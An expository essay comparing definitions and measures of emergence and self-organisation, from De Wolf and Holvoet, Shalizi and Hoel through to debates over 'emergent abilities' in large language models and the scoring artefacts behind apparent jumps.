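*Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) is the most systematic attempt to separate the two terms. It collects the features that other researchers had attributed to each concept and builds a working definition from each list.

In their definition, a system exhibits emergence when interactions between its parts produce, over time, something coherent at the macro level that is novel with respect to the individual parts. By novel they mean that no part explicitly represents the global behaviour. The behaviour is still implicit in what the parts do together, so this is not strong emergence. Control must also be decentralised, because no part could direct the whole without a plan of it. The parts and the whole influence each other, as when ants make a trail that then steers them.

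Finally, an emergent pattern must tolerate the loss of parts. A traffic jam, for example, can continue after all the cars that were first in it have left. De Wolf and Holvoet derive this tolerance from the absence of a central plan, but a pattern can lack a central plan and still not tolerate loss. In a row of falling dominoes, no domino contains a plan of the wave, yet the wave stops if one is missing. Tolerance is therefore an additional and quite demanding requirement.

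Self-organization, in their definition, is a dynamic and adaptive process in which systems "acquire and maintain structure themselves, without external control". This requires order to increase. They cite Shalizi's dissertation for a formal version, which uses statistical complexity, the average amount of information about its past that a process stores. Self-organization also requires autonomy, meaning that the system may take in data but not instructions about how to arrange itself. For example, plugging a new device into a computer is ordinary input. If the computer then finds and sets up the right software by itself, it is self-organizing in this respect. If the user has to install the software, it is not.

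The third requirement is adaptability, which means that the system has to keep its structure, or find a new one, when its surroundings change. This takes constant activity, so De Wolf and Holvoet say that a self-organizing system must be far from equilibrium. Their list for emergence also includes a kind of robustness, but there it means that the pattern has to survive the replacement of its parts.

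These definitions only partly support Steinhardt's objection to the Stanford report. Behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed" sounds like behaviour without external control, a mark of self-organization, but it sounds at least as much like behaviour that no part represents, a mark of emergence. The Stanford wording also leaves out rising order and adaptability, both of which De Wolf and Holvoet require for self-organization. Steinhardt's own criterion, a qualitative change from varying a quantity, is in neither definition. The closest match is a remark that new emergent behaviour can correspond to a bifurcation, a point at which a system gains new attractors.

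### The four combinations

An ant trail satisfies both definitions. It is emergent because no ant has a representation of the trail, and the trail survives the loss of any one ant. It is self-organizing because order increases as the ants gather on a few paths without instructions from outside. Adaptability is harder to achieve because positive feedback strengthens whichever path is ahead, and by itself could keep a colony on a path that no longer leads to food. De Wolf and Holvoet therefore say that adaptive systems also need negative feedback. Evaporation provides this on an ant trail by removing the scent from paths that ants stop using.

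De Wolf and Holvoet describe self-organization without emergence in a group of agents that each hold a model of the behaviour they are to achieve together. For example, a dozen scattered warehouse robots could all store the same drawing of a ring, agree by radio on who goes where, and close the gap if one of them breaks down. The group becomes more ordered and copes with disturbances, but the ring is not novel because every robot already has a drawing of it. A group's behaviour is also not emergent if a single leader holds the plan, even if the members can elect a new leader, or if every member is indispensable.

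One could object that the drawing is an instruction from outside, since an engineer put it there. A 2005 definition addresses this by describing self-organization as a process that lets a system change its organization without explicit external command "during its execution time". The lecture slides *Self-Organisation in Multi-Agent Systems* give this definition and credit it to Giovanna Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues. By this standard, the robots can still count as self-organizing if an engineer gives them the drawing beforehand, but not if someone radios them a command halfway through.

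De Wolf and Holvoet give the volume of a gas in a steady state as an example of emergence without self-organization. They write that the volume results from attraction and repulsion between the particles, while the amount of structure in the gas stays the same. But a gas fills its container, so the container determines the volume. Pressure would be a better example, because it comes from countless collisions and no single molecule has it. Even then, their definition requires an emergent property to arise over time, and nothing new arises in a steady gas. They relax this requirement by saying that the initial conditions are enough to produce the property.

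Other cases are more convincing. De Wolf and Holvoet also mention systems whose parts interact to make the whole chaotic, so that it keeps switching between behaviours. They do not count this emergent chaos as organization because it serves no function. Steinhardt's melting ice is another example. Shalizi writes that many phase transitions, such as crystal growth, look self-organizing, and that the same transitions in reverse would be self-disorganization. Melting is crystal growth in reverse, so the molecules lose their regular arrangement while the water gains the ability to flow, which no single molecule has.

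A row of books that a librarian has put in alphabetical order is an example of neither emergence nor self-organization. It passes several of the tests, since no book contains the order of the whole row, the order increased as the librarian worked, and it survives the removal of any book. But the books do not interact, and the librarian planned the order and carried it out. The row also does not correct itself if a visitor puts a book back in the wrong place.

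| Requirement | Ant trail | Robots with the plan | Gas at steady pressure | Sorted books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No part represents the whole | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arises from interaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decentralised control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tolerates losing parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order rises | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No external control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
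| Adapts to keep its structure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Both | Self-organization only | Emergence only | Neither |

The last column depends on treating the librarian as outside the system. If the system includes the library's staff, order increases without outside instructions, and someone will eventually put the stray book back. The library is then, like the robots, a self-organizing system in which one part holds the plan. This is what Ashby meant by enlarging the self.

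### Cause or effect

Emergence and self-organization occur together in most of the systems that researchers study, and De Wolf and Holvoet found two views of how they are connected. In one, self-organization is the interactions between the parts, and these interactions cause the emergent property. Steinhardt's remark that self-organizing systems tend to produce emergent behaviour fits this view, as does a saying reported in *The Re-emergence of "Emergence"* that emergence is what self-organizing processes produce.

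In *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural* (2025), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes self-organization as a process in which components interact at random until they settle into a stable configuration. In a piece of iron, for example, each atom has a tiny magnetic field, and at first these fields point in all directions. A few neighbouring atoms line up by chance. This arrangement is more stable than the alternatives, and the combined field of the aligned atoms pulls others into line, which makes the field stronger still. Eventually all the atoms point the same way and the iron is a magnet. The final direction is unpredictable because it depends on the first chance alignment.

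In the other view, self-organization is the effect and is itself an emergent property. The argument is that the parts of self-organizing systems usually move in complicated, disordered ways, so order can increase only at the level of the whole. For example, ants on a trail continue to veer from side to side, but their distribution over the arena becomes more orderly.

For the ants and the magnet, these views do not conflict, because one uses "self-organization" for the interactions and the other uses it for the growing order they produce. The views conflict with the table above only if they are treated as general laws. Self-organization could then never occur without emergence, and melting ice would be impossible to classify because emergence would always have to come from self-organization. De Wolf and Holvoet offer the two views only for systems that have both emergence and self-organization.

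### Does either imply the other?

Emergence and self-organization do not seem to imply each other, since melting ice is a fairly clear example of one without the other. Some writers consider them so closely linked that the terms are almost interchangeable, and many systems do have both. For example, the slime mould *Dictyostelium* lives as separate cells until a chemical signal brings them together into a single mass, and the scientific literature presents it as a model of both emergence and self-organization. But such examples don't show that either one implies the other.

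De Wolf and Holvoet attribute much of the overlap to loose usage, and criticize some well-known authors for defining self-organization with what is really a definition of emergence. Some published statements about the two terms are hard to reconcile. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) says that self-organization "results from emergence" and, in the same sentence, that a self-organized system may not generate emergent phenomena. These claims are consistent only if the emergence that comes before self-organization differs from any that comes after. By contrast, *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) defines emergence and self-organization so that one is high whenever the other is low.

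Heylighen connects the concepts more closely than most, but one of his examples, a car, shows emergence without self-organization. He counts the car's maximum speed as emergent because no component has a maximum speed by itself, and he says that a designer imposed the car's organization from outside. De Wolf and Holvoet would probably not accept this as emergence, since a car stops working if it loses certain parts.

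A more precise disagreement comes from two roboticists at George Mason University, Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*. They hold that self-organization implies "non-trivial emergence", which would leave the robots with the plan without a category. They sort systems by what the movement of each part depends on:

nominal emergence: change in robot *i* = *f*(state of robot *i*, its control input, time)

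weak emergence: change in robot *i* = *f*(states of all the robots, its control input, time)

Their "weak" emergence requires feedback between the parts and, unlike Bedau's, does not depend on whether a short-cut derivation exists. They define self-organization as a process in which individuals create global behaviour purely by interacting with one another. This requires interaction, so it is possible only from the second level upwards.

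Vega and Nowzari's main example is six agents that circle a common centre. If the six are attached to one rigid disc, there is only one object and no emergence. If each agent separately follows a current or a preset path, the emergence is nominal and there is no self-organization. They compare the second case to a charity race in Chicago in which more than 75,000 rubber ducks float down the river in what looks like a flock. They therefore agree with De Wolf and Holvoet that emergence can occur without self-organization.

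In a third version, each agent has a sensor that detects only whether another agent is in view ahead. The agent turns one way if there is one and the other way if not. Under the right conditions, this rule produces a steady circle, although nothing in the rule specifies a circle. In a fourth version, engineers have designed the controller specifically to form a circle, and each agent uses the positions of the centre and its neighbours to keep its place. Vega and Nowzari class both versions as weakly emergent, but they say the fourth is not a swarm, because its agents are aware of what they must do to create the circle.

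The fourth version closely resembles the robots with the drawing, where De Wolf and Holvoet find no emergence. The two pairs of researchers can describe the mechanism in the same way, but they disagree about whether emergence requires only that the parts respond to one another, or also that no part contains the result. The second condition seems worth keeping, because it distinguishes systems whose behaviour an engineer could determine by inspecting each part from systems where this would not work. Without it, Vega and Nowzari's claim is true, but mainly because of how they define the two terms.

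They also think the classification depends on the observer, since all four versions can look identical from outside. Two people watching the same circle may disagree about what kind of emergence it is, or whether it is emergence at all, because they know different things about how the agents work.

### How the description changes the answer

Carlos Gershenson and Heylighen had made a stronger claim in 2003. For Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, the answer depends on how the observer chooses to describe a system, even when everyone knows all the facts. They measure disorder by entropy, which is high when many states are about equally likely and low when a few are much likelier than the rest:

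*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each state and the sum runs over all states. Their example has four detailed states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. At first the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. Later they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. An observer can keep all four states apart or merge them into two pairs, and there is more than one way to pair them.

| Description | Entropy before | Entropy after | Disorder |
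|---|---|---|---|
| All four states | 1.72 | 1.97 | Rises |
| a1 with a2, b1 with b2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | Falls slightly |
| a1 with b1, a2 with b2 | 0.72 | 1.00 | Rises |

In the second row, for instance, the combined probability of the two "a" states falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the split becomes less even and entropy falls. Although all three rows describe the same change, the system organizes itself according to the second row and disorganizes itself according to the other two.

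The same thing happens in a simulated swarm when scattered, motionless agents gather into a moving group. Their positions become more ordered because they are close together, but their velocities become less ordered because they were all zero at first and now vary. The choice of scale matters too. An ant colony does not look self-organizing to someone who treats it as a single element of an ecosystem, or to someone who only lists what each ant does.

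Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organization is a way of modelling systems, not a class of systems. They accept Ashby's loose thesis and say that even an ideal gas can count as self-organizing if we call its final state "ordered" when it has spread evenly through the container. The gas in De Wolf and Holvoet's example has already settled, so the two accounts contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

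Their own mathematics limits the claim, however. They point out that entropy can fall only if the system's rule favours some states, so that on balance probability flows into those states from the others. If the rule favours no state in a given description, the system cannot organize itself under that description, even if an observer calls it self-organizing. Their argument also covers only order, not whether something outside the system produced it. Answering that question requires defining the system's boundary.

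## Can emergence and self-organization be measured?

Gershenson and Heylighen's example showed that the same change can look like a gain or a loss of order, depending on which states an observer merges. A principle for deciding which states belong together would limit the observer's freedom. In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, Shalizi bases this principle on prediction, grouping histories of a system that lead to the same expectations about its future. He uses this idea to define one measure of self-organization and another of emergence, so it is possible to calculate whether either can occur without the other.

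### Causal states and statistical complexity

A device that emits a 0 or a 1 every second may have a very long record of past outputs, but much of that record is usually irrelevant to what comes next. Shalizi puts two past records in the same group if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other, and he calls these groups causal states. Someone who knows only the current causal state can predict the device's output as well as someone who has the whole record. Any coarser grouping would make some predictions worse.

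The statistical complexity *C* is the average amount of information it takes to specify the causal state:

*C* = *H*(causal states)

where *H* is the same entropy that Gershenson and Heylighen used, but the states are now the ones that matter for prediction.

If the device behaves like a fair coin, no record of its past output helps predict what comes next, so all records belong to a single causal state and the statistical complexity *C* is 0. If 0 and 1 strictly alternate, a record ending in 0 implies a different future from one ending in 1, so there are two causal states, each with probability 1/2, and *C* is 1 bit. Shalizi defines self-organization as a self-generated increase in statistical complexity. By this definition, a device that starts out like a coin and settles into strict alternation has self-organized, provided nothing outside it caused the change.

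If the device instead got stuck on 0 forever, *C* would be 0 both before and after, although the entropy of its output would have fallen. *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, 2004) argues that entropy is a poor measure of organization, because a standard model of magnets has very little entropy at low temperatures but "no discernible organization", whereas living things are organized and never have very low entropy. Heylighen's piece of iron is an awkward case because, measured by *C*, it ends up no more organized than it began. *C* is 0 when the atoms point in random directions and 0 again once they all point the same way, though it may have been higher in between, while patches of aligned atoms were forming.

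Shalizi and colleagues checked the measure against simulated patterns that people can judge by eye. They used a grid of 300 by 300 cells, each with one of four colours in a fixed cycle. A cell moves on to the next colour if at least *T* of its neighbours have that colour. They ran 30 simulations for each *T* from 1 to 4, all starting from random colours. At each step, they estimated *C* by comparing each cell's surroundings just before with what happened just after.

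With *T* = 1 the cells flicker in small local cycles. With *T* = 2 the grid fills with rotating spiral waves, with *T* = 3 waves form, collide and break up, and with *T* = 4 the grid freezes into solid blocks of colour. From watching these patterns, the researchers expected *C* to start at zero and level off, with the highest values for the spirals and the second highest for the colliding waves, and the results matched. They had been unsure whether the frozen blocks were more organized than the flickering cells, and *C* was higher for the blocks. This is good evidence that the measure matches intuition, though only for one family of simple models.

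The simulated grids received no input, so any rise in *C* had to come from the grids themselves. For systems with structured input, Shalizi and colleagues wrote that "we need, but lack" a way to work out how much of the rise that input causes. They suggested replacing the input with statistically similar noise and checking how much of the rise remains. Training data is highly structured input, so a rise in *C* while a neural network trains would not be enough to show that the network had organized itself.

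### Predictive efficiency

For emergence, Shalizi uses a second quantity, *E*, the information that a system's past carries about its future:

*E* = (uncertainty about the future) − (uncertainty about the future once the past is known)

*E* cannot exceed *C*, because the causal state contains all the information the past provides about the future. The ratio *E*/*C*, called the predictive efficiency, is the share of the stored information that helps predict the future. According to the thesis, a coarser description of a process is emergent if it has higher predictive efficiency than the more detailed description.

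The strictly alternating signal has an efficiency of 1. An observer has to remember one bit, the last symbol, and this removes one bit of uncertainty about the future. A signal in which 0 is always followed by 1, while 1 is followed by either symbol equally often, is less efficient. In the long run, a third of its symbols are 0 and two thirds are 1. Its causal states also correspond to the last symbol, so *C* is the entropy of a split of 1/3 to 2/3, which is about 0.918 bits. Someone who knows nothing of the past is also about 0.918 bits uncertain about the next symbol. Someone who knows the last symbol is certain after a 0 and one bit uncertain after a 1, which averages about 0.667 bits. The difference, *E*, is about 0.252 bits.

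If a machine emits both signals side by side and they are independent of each other, their *C* values add, and so do their *E* values.

| Description | *C* | *E* | *E*/*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating signal only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irregular signal only | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.27 |
| Both signals | 1.918 | 1.252 | 0.65 |

Ignoring the irregular signal raises the efficiency from 0.65 to 1, so the coarser description is emergent. But the machine has behaved the same way throughout and *C* has not risen, so there is no self-organization. The device that settled from noise into alternation did organize itself, but its most detailed description already has an efficiency of 1, so no coarser description can be emergent. Under these definitions, neither concept implies the other, as De Wolf and Holvoet concluded from verbal definitions.

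The example also shows that this definition of emergence requires very little. The two signals do not interact, and the "emergent" description describes only one of them. By this definition, someone who ignored everything in a city except a regularly blinking light would have found emergence. Most of the definitions from philosophy and physics would exclude this case because they require a property that only the whole has, and the blinking belongs to one part.

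Shalizi and colleagues consider *C* a property of the system rather than of any particular model of it. This is true once someone has chosen what to record. Two people with the same record of 0s and 1s will calculate the same *C*, but a third who records only every second symbol of the alternating signal will see a constant and get 0. The dependence on an observer's knowledge that Vega and Nowzari describe does not affect *C*, because *C* is calculated without reference to the process behind a pattern.

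### Effective information

*C* and *E* are about prediction from observed behaviour. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure causation instead, by asking what would happen if an experimenter put a system into each of its possible states. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares descriptions of a system by their effective information. One of the examples is a system with four states. The first three scramble evenly among themselves and the fourth always leads to itself:

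```
             probability of the next state
               1      2      3      4
from 1        1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 2        1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 3        1/3    1/3    1/3     0
from 4         0      0      0      1
```

The experimenter sets each of the *n* states equally often. Effective information is the average difference that the choice of state makes to what follows:

*EI* = (1/*n*) × Σ *D*(effects of state *i*, average effects of all states)

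where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, expresses in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. In this system the average effects are 1/4 for each state. The effects of state 1 differ from that average by log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and the same goes for states 2 and 3. State 4 differs by log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average of the four numbers is 0.81 bits.

If we group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, the system has two states and each always leads to itself. This raises effective information to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence and concludes that a coarse description (the map) can be better than the most detailed one (the territory).

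He explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy telephone line. Suppose someone wants to send twelve bits by setting the state and letting the receiver read the next one. With four separate states, each step carries two bits and the message takes six steps, but it will very probably contain errors because the first three states get mixed up. With two groups, the message takes twelve steps but arrives without errors. The gain in reliability outweighs the loss in speed.

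### The choice of interventions

The calculation compares two experiments. In the detailed description, the experimenter sets each of the four states a quarter of the time. In the coarse description, the experimenter sets each group half of the time, so state 4 comes up twice as often. If the experimenter keeps the detailed description but sets only states 1 and 4, each half of the time, the advantage of grouping disappears. State 1 leads to one of the first three states and state 4 leads to itself, so the outcome always reveals which one the experimenter chose. That gives 1 bit, the same as the coarse description. Hoel notes that 1 bit is the capacity of this system, the most information any choice of inputs can transmit, so no grouping could do better.

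In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the increase in effective information after grouping states "a normalization issue". In his example, states 1 to 7 of an eight-state system all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. Effective information is 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit after grouping the first seven. The second figure treats the two groups as equally likely, but if each of the eight states is equally likely, the group of seven should have a probability of 7/8. With that probability, the grouped description also gives 0.54 bits. More generally, anyone who knows a system's exact state can work out which group it belongs to, so knowing the exact state can never be worse for prediction than knowing only the group.

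*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, adds that it is often unclear what setting a group means. The standard example is total cholesterol. If two kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects on the heart, the effect of raising the total depends on which kind one adds. Hoel's theory resolves this by averaging equally over all members of a group, a choice the critique calls "entirely ad hoc".

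Averaging can also produce contradictions. Suppose that state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to itself, and that we group states 1 and 2. On average the system leaves the group half the time, so after two steps it should still be there one time in four. But it has always left after two steps, whichever of the two states it starts in. The answer depends on whether we group the states before or after leaving out the middle step. Effective information would not favour this grouping, but the critique found the same kind of inconsistency in Hoel's theory.

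In the 2016 paper, Hoel anticipated the complaint that an experimenter imposes the interventions, and answered that nature may drive some systems in the way that suits a coarse description. Aaronson pointed out that nature could just as well drive them in many other ways. Hoel responded to Aaronson in *a primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, and attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory.

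*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) offered a more substantial reply, testing other measures of causation and several ways of choosing the interventions. Coarse descriptions did better in every condition except one, the overall effective information with states weighted by how often they actually occur. Even there, some individual transitions showed a gain, although the average did not. The paper concludes that effective information is a conservative measure. The reply concedes Aaronson's mathematical point about effective information, and the dispute becomes whether the other measures are better.

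### The 2025 revision

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) drops effective information (EI) as the test for emergence, writing that the theory "should not be reliant on the assumptions behind the EI calculation". He had also found cases of emergence that the old measure missed. For example, suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads at random to any state in its own block. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, so the old measure detects no emergence.

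The new version starts from two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that the effect follows from it. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect occurs without it. Hoel also uses versions of these based on entropy, which he calls determinism and specificity. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when different states have different successors. The score of a description is

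score = determinism + specificity − 1

and causal emergence is the gain in this score from the detailed description to the coarse one. For the two blocks of four, the score rises from 1/3 to 1. Hoel still recommends setting all states equally often but says that the gain no longer depends on it.

We can check this on the four-state system. The table gives the information in bits and the new score for three choices of interventions.

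| States that the experimenter sets | Bits, four states | Bits, two groups | Score, four states | Score, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often within each description | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| The four states equally often in both | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Only states 1 and 4, equally often in both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Measured in bits, the coarse description scores higher only in the first row, where the two experiments differ. With the new score, it scores higher in every row, as Hoel says. The new score is the number of bits divided by log₂ of the number of states, so the bits are divided by 2 for the four states and by 1 for the two groups. In the second and third rows, the whole gain comes from this division. The coarse description scores higher because it leaves out which of the first three states comes next, which nobody can predict.

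Whether this counts as causal emergence depends on what one wants from a causal explanation. Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The temperature was necessary for that reading, whereas the exact positions of all the particles in the room would be enough to predict it but were not necessary, because countless other arrangements would have given the same reading. It seems reasonable to prefer an explanation that leaves out whatever made no difference. Aaronson could agree, since he thinks opponents of emergence accept higher-level causation and only deny that it is surprising or threatens reductionism.

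The revision deals better with some of the other criticisms. Hoel now discards any coarse description that is inconsistent with the behaviour of the detailed one, which should exclude groupings like the one that predicted one time in four. He also merges states step by step and records the gain at each step to measure how widely the gains are spread, instead of looking for a single best level. The spread was 1.67 bits in an eight-state system where most of the gain came at the last step, and 2.07 bits in a similar system with some structure at intermediate levels.

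The result depends on the order in which one merges the states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and twenty in more than 51 trillion. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the analysis from one sequence of groupings to the whole hierarchy of scales, which removes the dependence on order. For large systems, researchers still need shortcuts to avoid searching the whole hierarchy.

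### Neural networks

Most of the applications Hoel lists are to other systems, such as cellular automata, brain scans and gene networks. Researchers have also trained neural networks to look for causal emergence in data, but they weren't measuring it in the networks themselves.

One of Hoel's earlier examples resembles a neural network. It has six units, each of which switches on only if both of its inputs were on a step earlier, a rule that an artificial neuron can easily follow. He found 2.43 bits of effective information for the six units and 3 bits for the best coarse description. The system contains no randomness, so the gain comes entirely from different states that lead to the same successor. Trained networks also usually give the same output probabilities for the same input, so any causal emergence in them must come from many inputs having the same result, as when an image classifier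 gives the same label to thousands of different photographs of cats.

The size of the gain would depend heavily on how finely one describes the network. The values inside a network lie on a nearly continuous scale, but these measures require separate states. For example, a single neuron might output 0 for any input below 0.5 and 1 for any input from 0.5 to 1. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, Hoel's 2025 score is 1 and no grouping can improve on it. If we divide it into four equal intervals, the score is 0.5, and merging them into two halves raises it to 1. With 1,024 intervals, the score starts at 0.1. The "amount of emergence" is therefore 0, 0.5 or 0.9 for the same neuron. Effective information is 1 bit in every case, so by the old measure there would be no emergence.

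Engineers often convert a trained network to a less precise number format to save memory, with little effect on what it does. If the computer's number format were taken as the most detailed level, this conversion would reduce the network's measured emergence even if its behaviour stayed the same.

Researchers can also measure a network's weights. Krakauer and colleagues describe work by Guth and Ménard, still in preparation in 2025, on double descent in a convolutional network, a type used mostly for images. In double descent, the loss on new data falls as researchers make a network larger, then rises, then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues do not accept double descent itself as evidence of emergence, because simple statistical methods such as fitting a straight line to data can show it too. But Guth and Ménard found that the peak in the loss coincides with a change in how the weights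 are organized.

The spectrum of the weights lists how much the weights vary in each of many independent directions, from largest to smallest. At the peak, the spectrum changed from exponential to scale-free. In an exponential spectrum, each value is a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is one half, the tenth value is only 1/512 of the first. A scale-free spectrum falls much more slowly, so many more directions contribute substantially. In a simple case, the tenth value is a tenth of the first. Krakauer and colleagues compare the change to a phase transition and find it more persuasive than a jump in a test score because it concerns the network's internal organization.

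Of the three kinds of evidence discussed here, the weight spectrum is the most direct evidence that a trained network can reorganize as a quantity changes, so it fits Steinhardt's definition of emergence well. It is weaker evidence for emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it, which requires a coarse description that still predicts what the system will do. The spectrum records how much the weights vary in each direction but not what the directions are, so two networks with the same spectrum could perform entirely different tasks.

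A suitable coarse description is harder to find for a network than for a gas. Molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, so averages lose little that matters, but training adjusts every weight individually. Krakauer and colleagues also quote Anthropic's finding that a faithful account of a language model's mechanisms seems to need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". A good way to test any proposed coarse description, including the spectrum, would be to predict from it how a network will behave on new inputs or after further training, and compare those predictions with ones made from the full set of weights.

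## What do machine-learning researchers mean by emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues want a coarse description that predicts what a network will do, and they complain that almost all discussions of emergence in language models lack one. The researchers who build and test these models usually mean something else by "emergence", and they don't all mean the same thing.

### Four usages

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critical review of popular claims about language models, found at least four usages of "emergent" in current research. According to these, a property is emergent if

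- a model has it without explicit training for it;
- the model learned it from its pre-training data, the broad mass of text that a model learns from before anyone adapts it to particular tasks;
- smaller models lack it and larger models have it; or
- it appears sharply as models grow, at a size that nobody could foresee.

Their example of "without explicit training" is the Stanford report's remark about few-shot learning in GPT-3. They call "learned from pre-training data" the opposite of this, but whether the two exclude each other depends on what it means to train a model for something. Suppose a model can translate French because its training text included pages in both French and English, though nobody chose translation as a goal. If including those pages counts as training for translation, the ability is emergent only in the "learned" sense. If training for translation requires choosing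 it as a goal, the ability is emergent in both senses.

Rogers and Luccioni therefore split "without explicit training" into a loose version and a strict one. In the loose version, the training data may have included relevant examples, as long as the developers didn't know about them. They write that training a language model would then be "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". For example, ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves, but the web has many published games.

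The strict version requires that the model had no training data for the property. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that any such property exists. To show that one does, researchers would have to rule out everything in the training data that could have served as a basis for the model's answers. They can't do this when a company keeps its data secret, and even with open data they have no good way to search for anything beyond exact matches. Writing new test questions does not solve the problem, because a new question may closely resemble an old one. In three popular question-answering tests, about 30 per cent of the questions had near-duplicates in the training set.

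Three-digit addition illustrates the difficulty. GPT-3's developers found very few of their test sums in the training data, so the model had probably not just memorized the answers. But *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on what language models can do, reports that success at arithmetic correlates closely with how often the numbers in a problem occur in text. A model with a general rule for addition would do equally well on rare numbers. GPT-3's addition therefore seems to go beyond its examples while still depending on them. The strict version does not allow for this partial dependence, and since the training data shapes every weight in a network, it is hard to imagine an ability that would satisfy it.

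Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models are emergent in roughly the philosophers' sense, because nobody can yet explain what a model encodes in terms of its weights. The same is true of a simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative, so they don't see this kind of emergence as special to large language models. It also depends on what researchers can currently explain, as it did for Lewes.

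### Absent in small models, present in large ones

The scale-based usage comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The definition is adapted from Steinhardt. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who co-wrote the Stanford report, also co-wrote this paper, so they adopted a version of their critic's definition within a year of the 2021 exchange.

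The older sense remained in use. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and Bommasani wrote that GPT-3 could multiply two-digit numbers without explicit training, and that only sufficiently large models could do such things. These are separate claims, since a model of any size could have an ability it wasn't explicitly trained for. "Could multiply" is generous, because the full GPT-3 got 29 per cent of these problems right in the few-shot setting, according to the results Brown and colleagues published.

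The standard example of emergence is three-digit addition. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of these sums right. The model with 13 billion weights got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The loss on text in general fell smoothly and predictably as the models grew. They compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any particular day. One task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change abruptly with little effect on the average loss.

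Wei and colleagues listed many more cases. In one test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. With one worked example, the full GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training only to predict the next word, and they suggested a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3 with 540 billion weights, and it scored above chance, which showed that the approach could work despite GPT-3's failure.

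The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion weights, while LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expected that better data and training could lower such thresholds, and this has happened. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on three-digit addition, and the models got between 98.5 and 100 per cent right. Their test was easier than GPT-3's because it left out sums that require carrying, but GPT-3's results in 2020 would have suggested that models of this size were too small for the task.

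The scale-based definition therefore makes sense only within a family of models that differ in size and little else. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) avoids this restriction by using pre-training loss instead of size. Under its definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A small, well-trained model can reach a lower loss than a large, poorly trained one, and should then have more abilities. This definition still requires comparable loss measurements, which are hard to get when models use different data or divide text into different units.

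The quantity can also be something other than size or loss, such as the precision with which a model's weights are stored. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, performance collapses when precision is reduced past a certain point, and larger models can withstand more compression before this happens. This collapse fits Steinhardt's definition as well as an ability that appears with size does.

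### Scoring and the appearance of a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has a five-symbol answer, and a model gets credit only if all five symbols are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, and mistakes in different places are independent, then

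probability of a correct answer = *p*⁵

More generally, the exponent is the length of the answer. Now suppose that *p* rises steadily as models grow.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The improvement per symbol is the same at each step, but the first step adds 14 percentage points to the share of correct answers and the second adds 42. Someone who looked only at the middle column would see a sudden jump in ability, even though the last column falls in a straight line.

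A short test can make the effect stronger. If a small model gets one answer in a thousand right, it has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions. Researchers would then report that the model lacks an ability it rarely shows.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, using GPT-3 and related models. As the models got larger, performance improved sharply when the researchers required the whole answer to be right, but smoothly when they counted the changes needed to correct the model's answer. Testing on more problems showed that even the smaller models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score.

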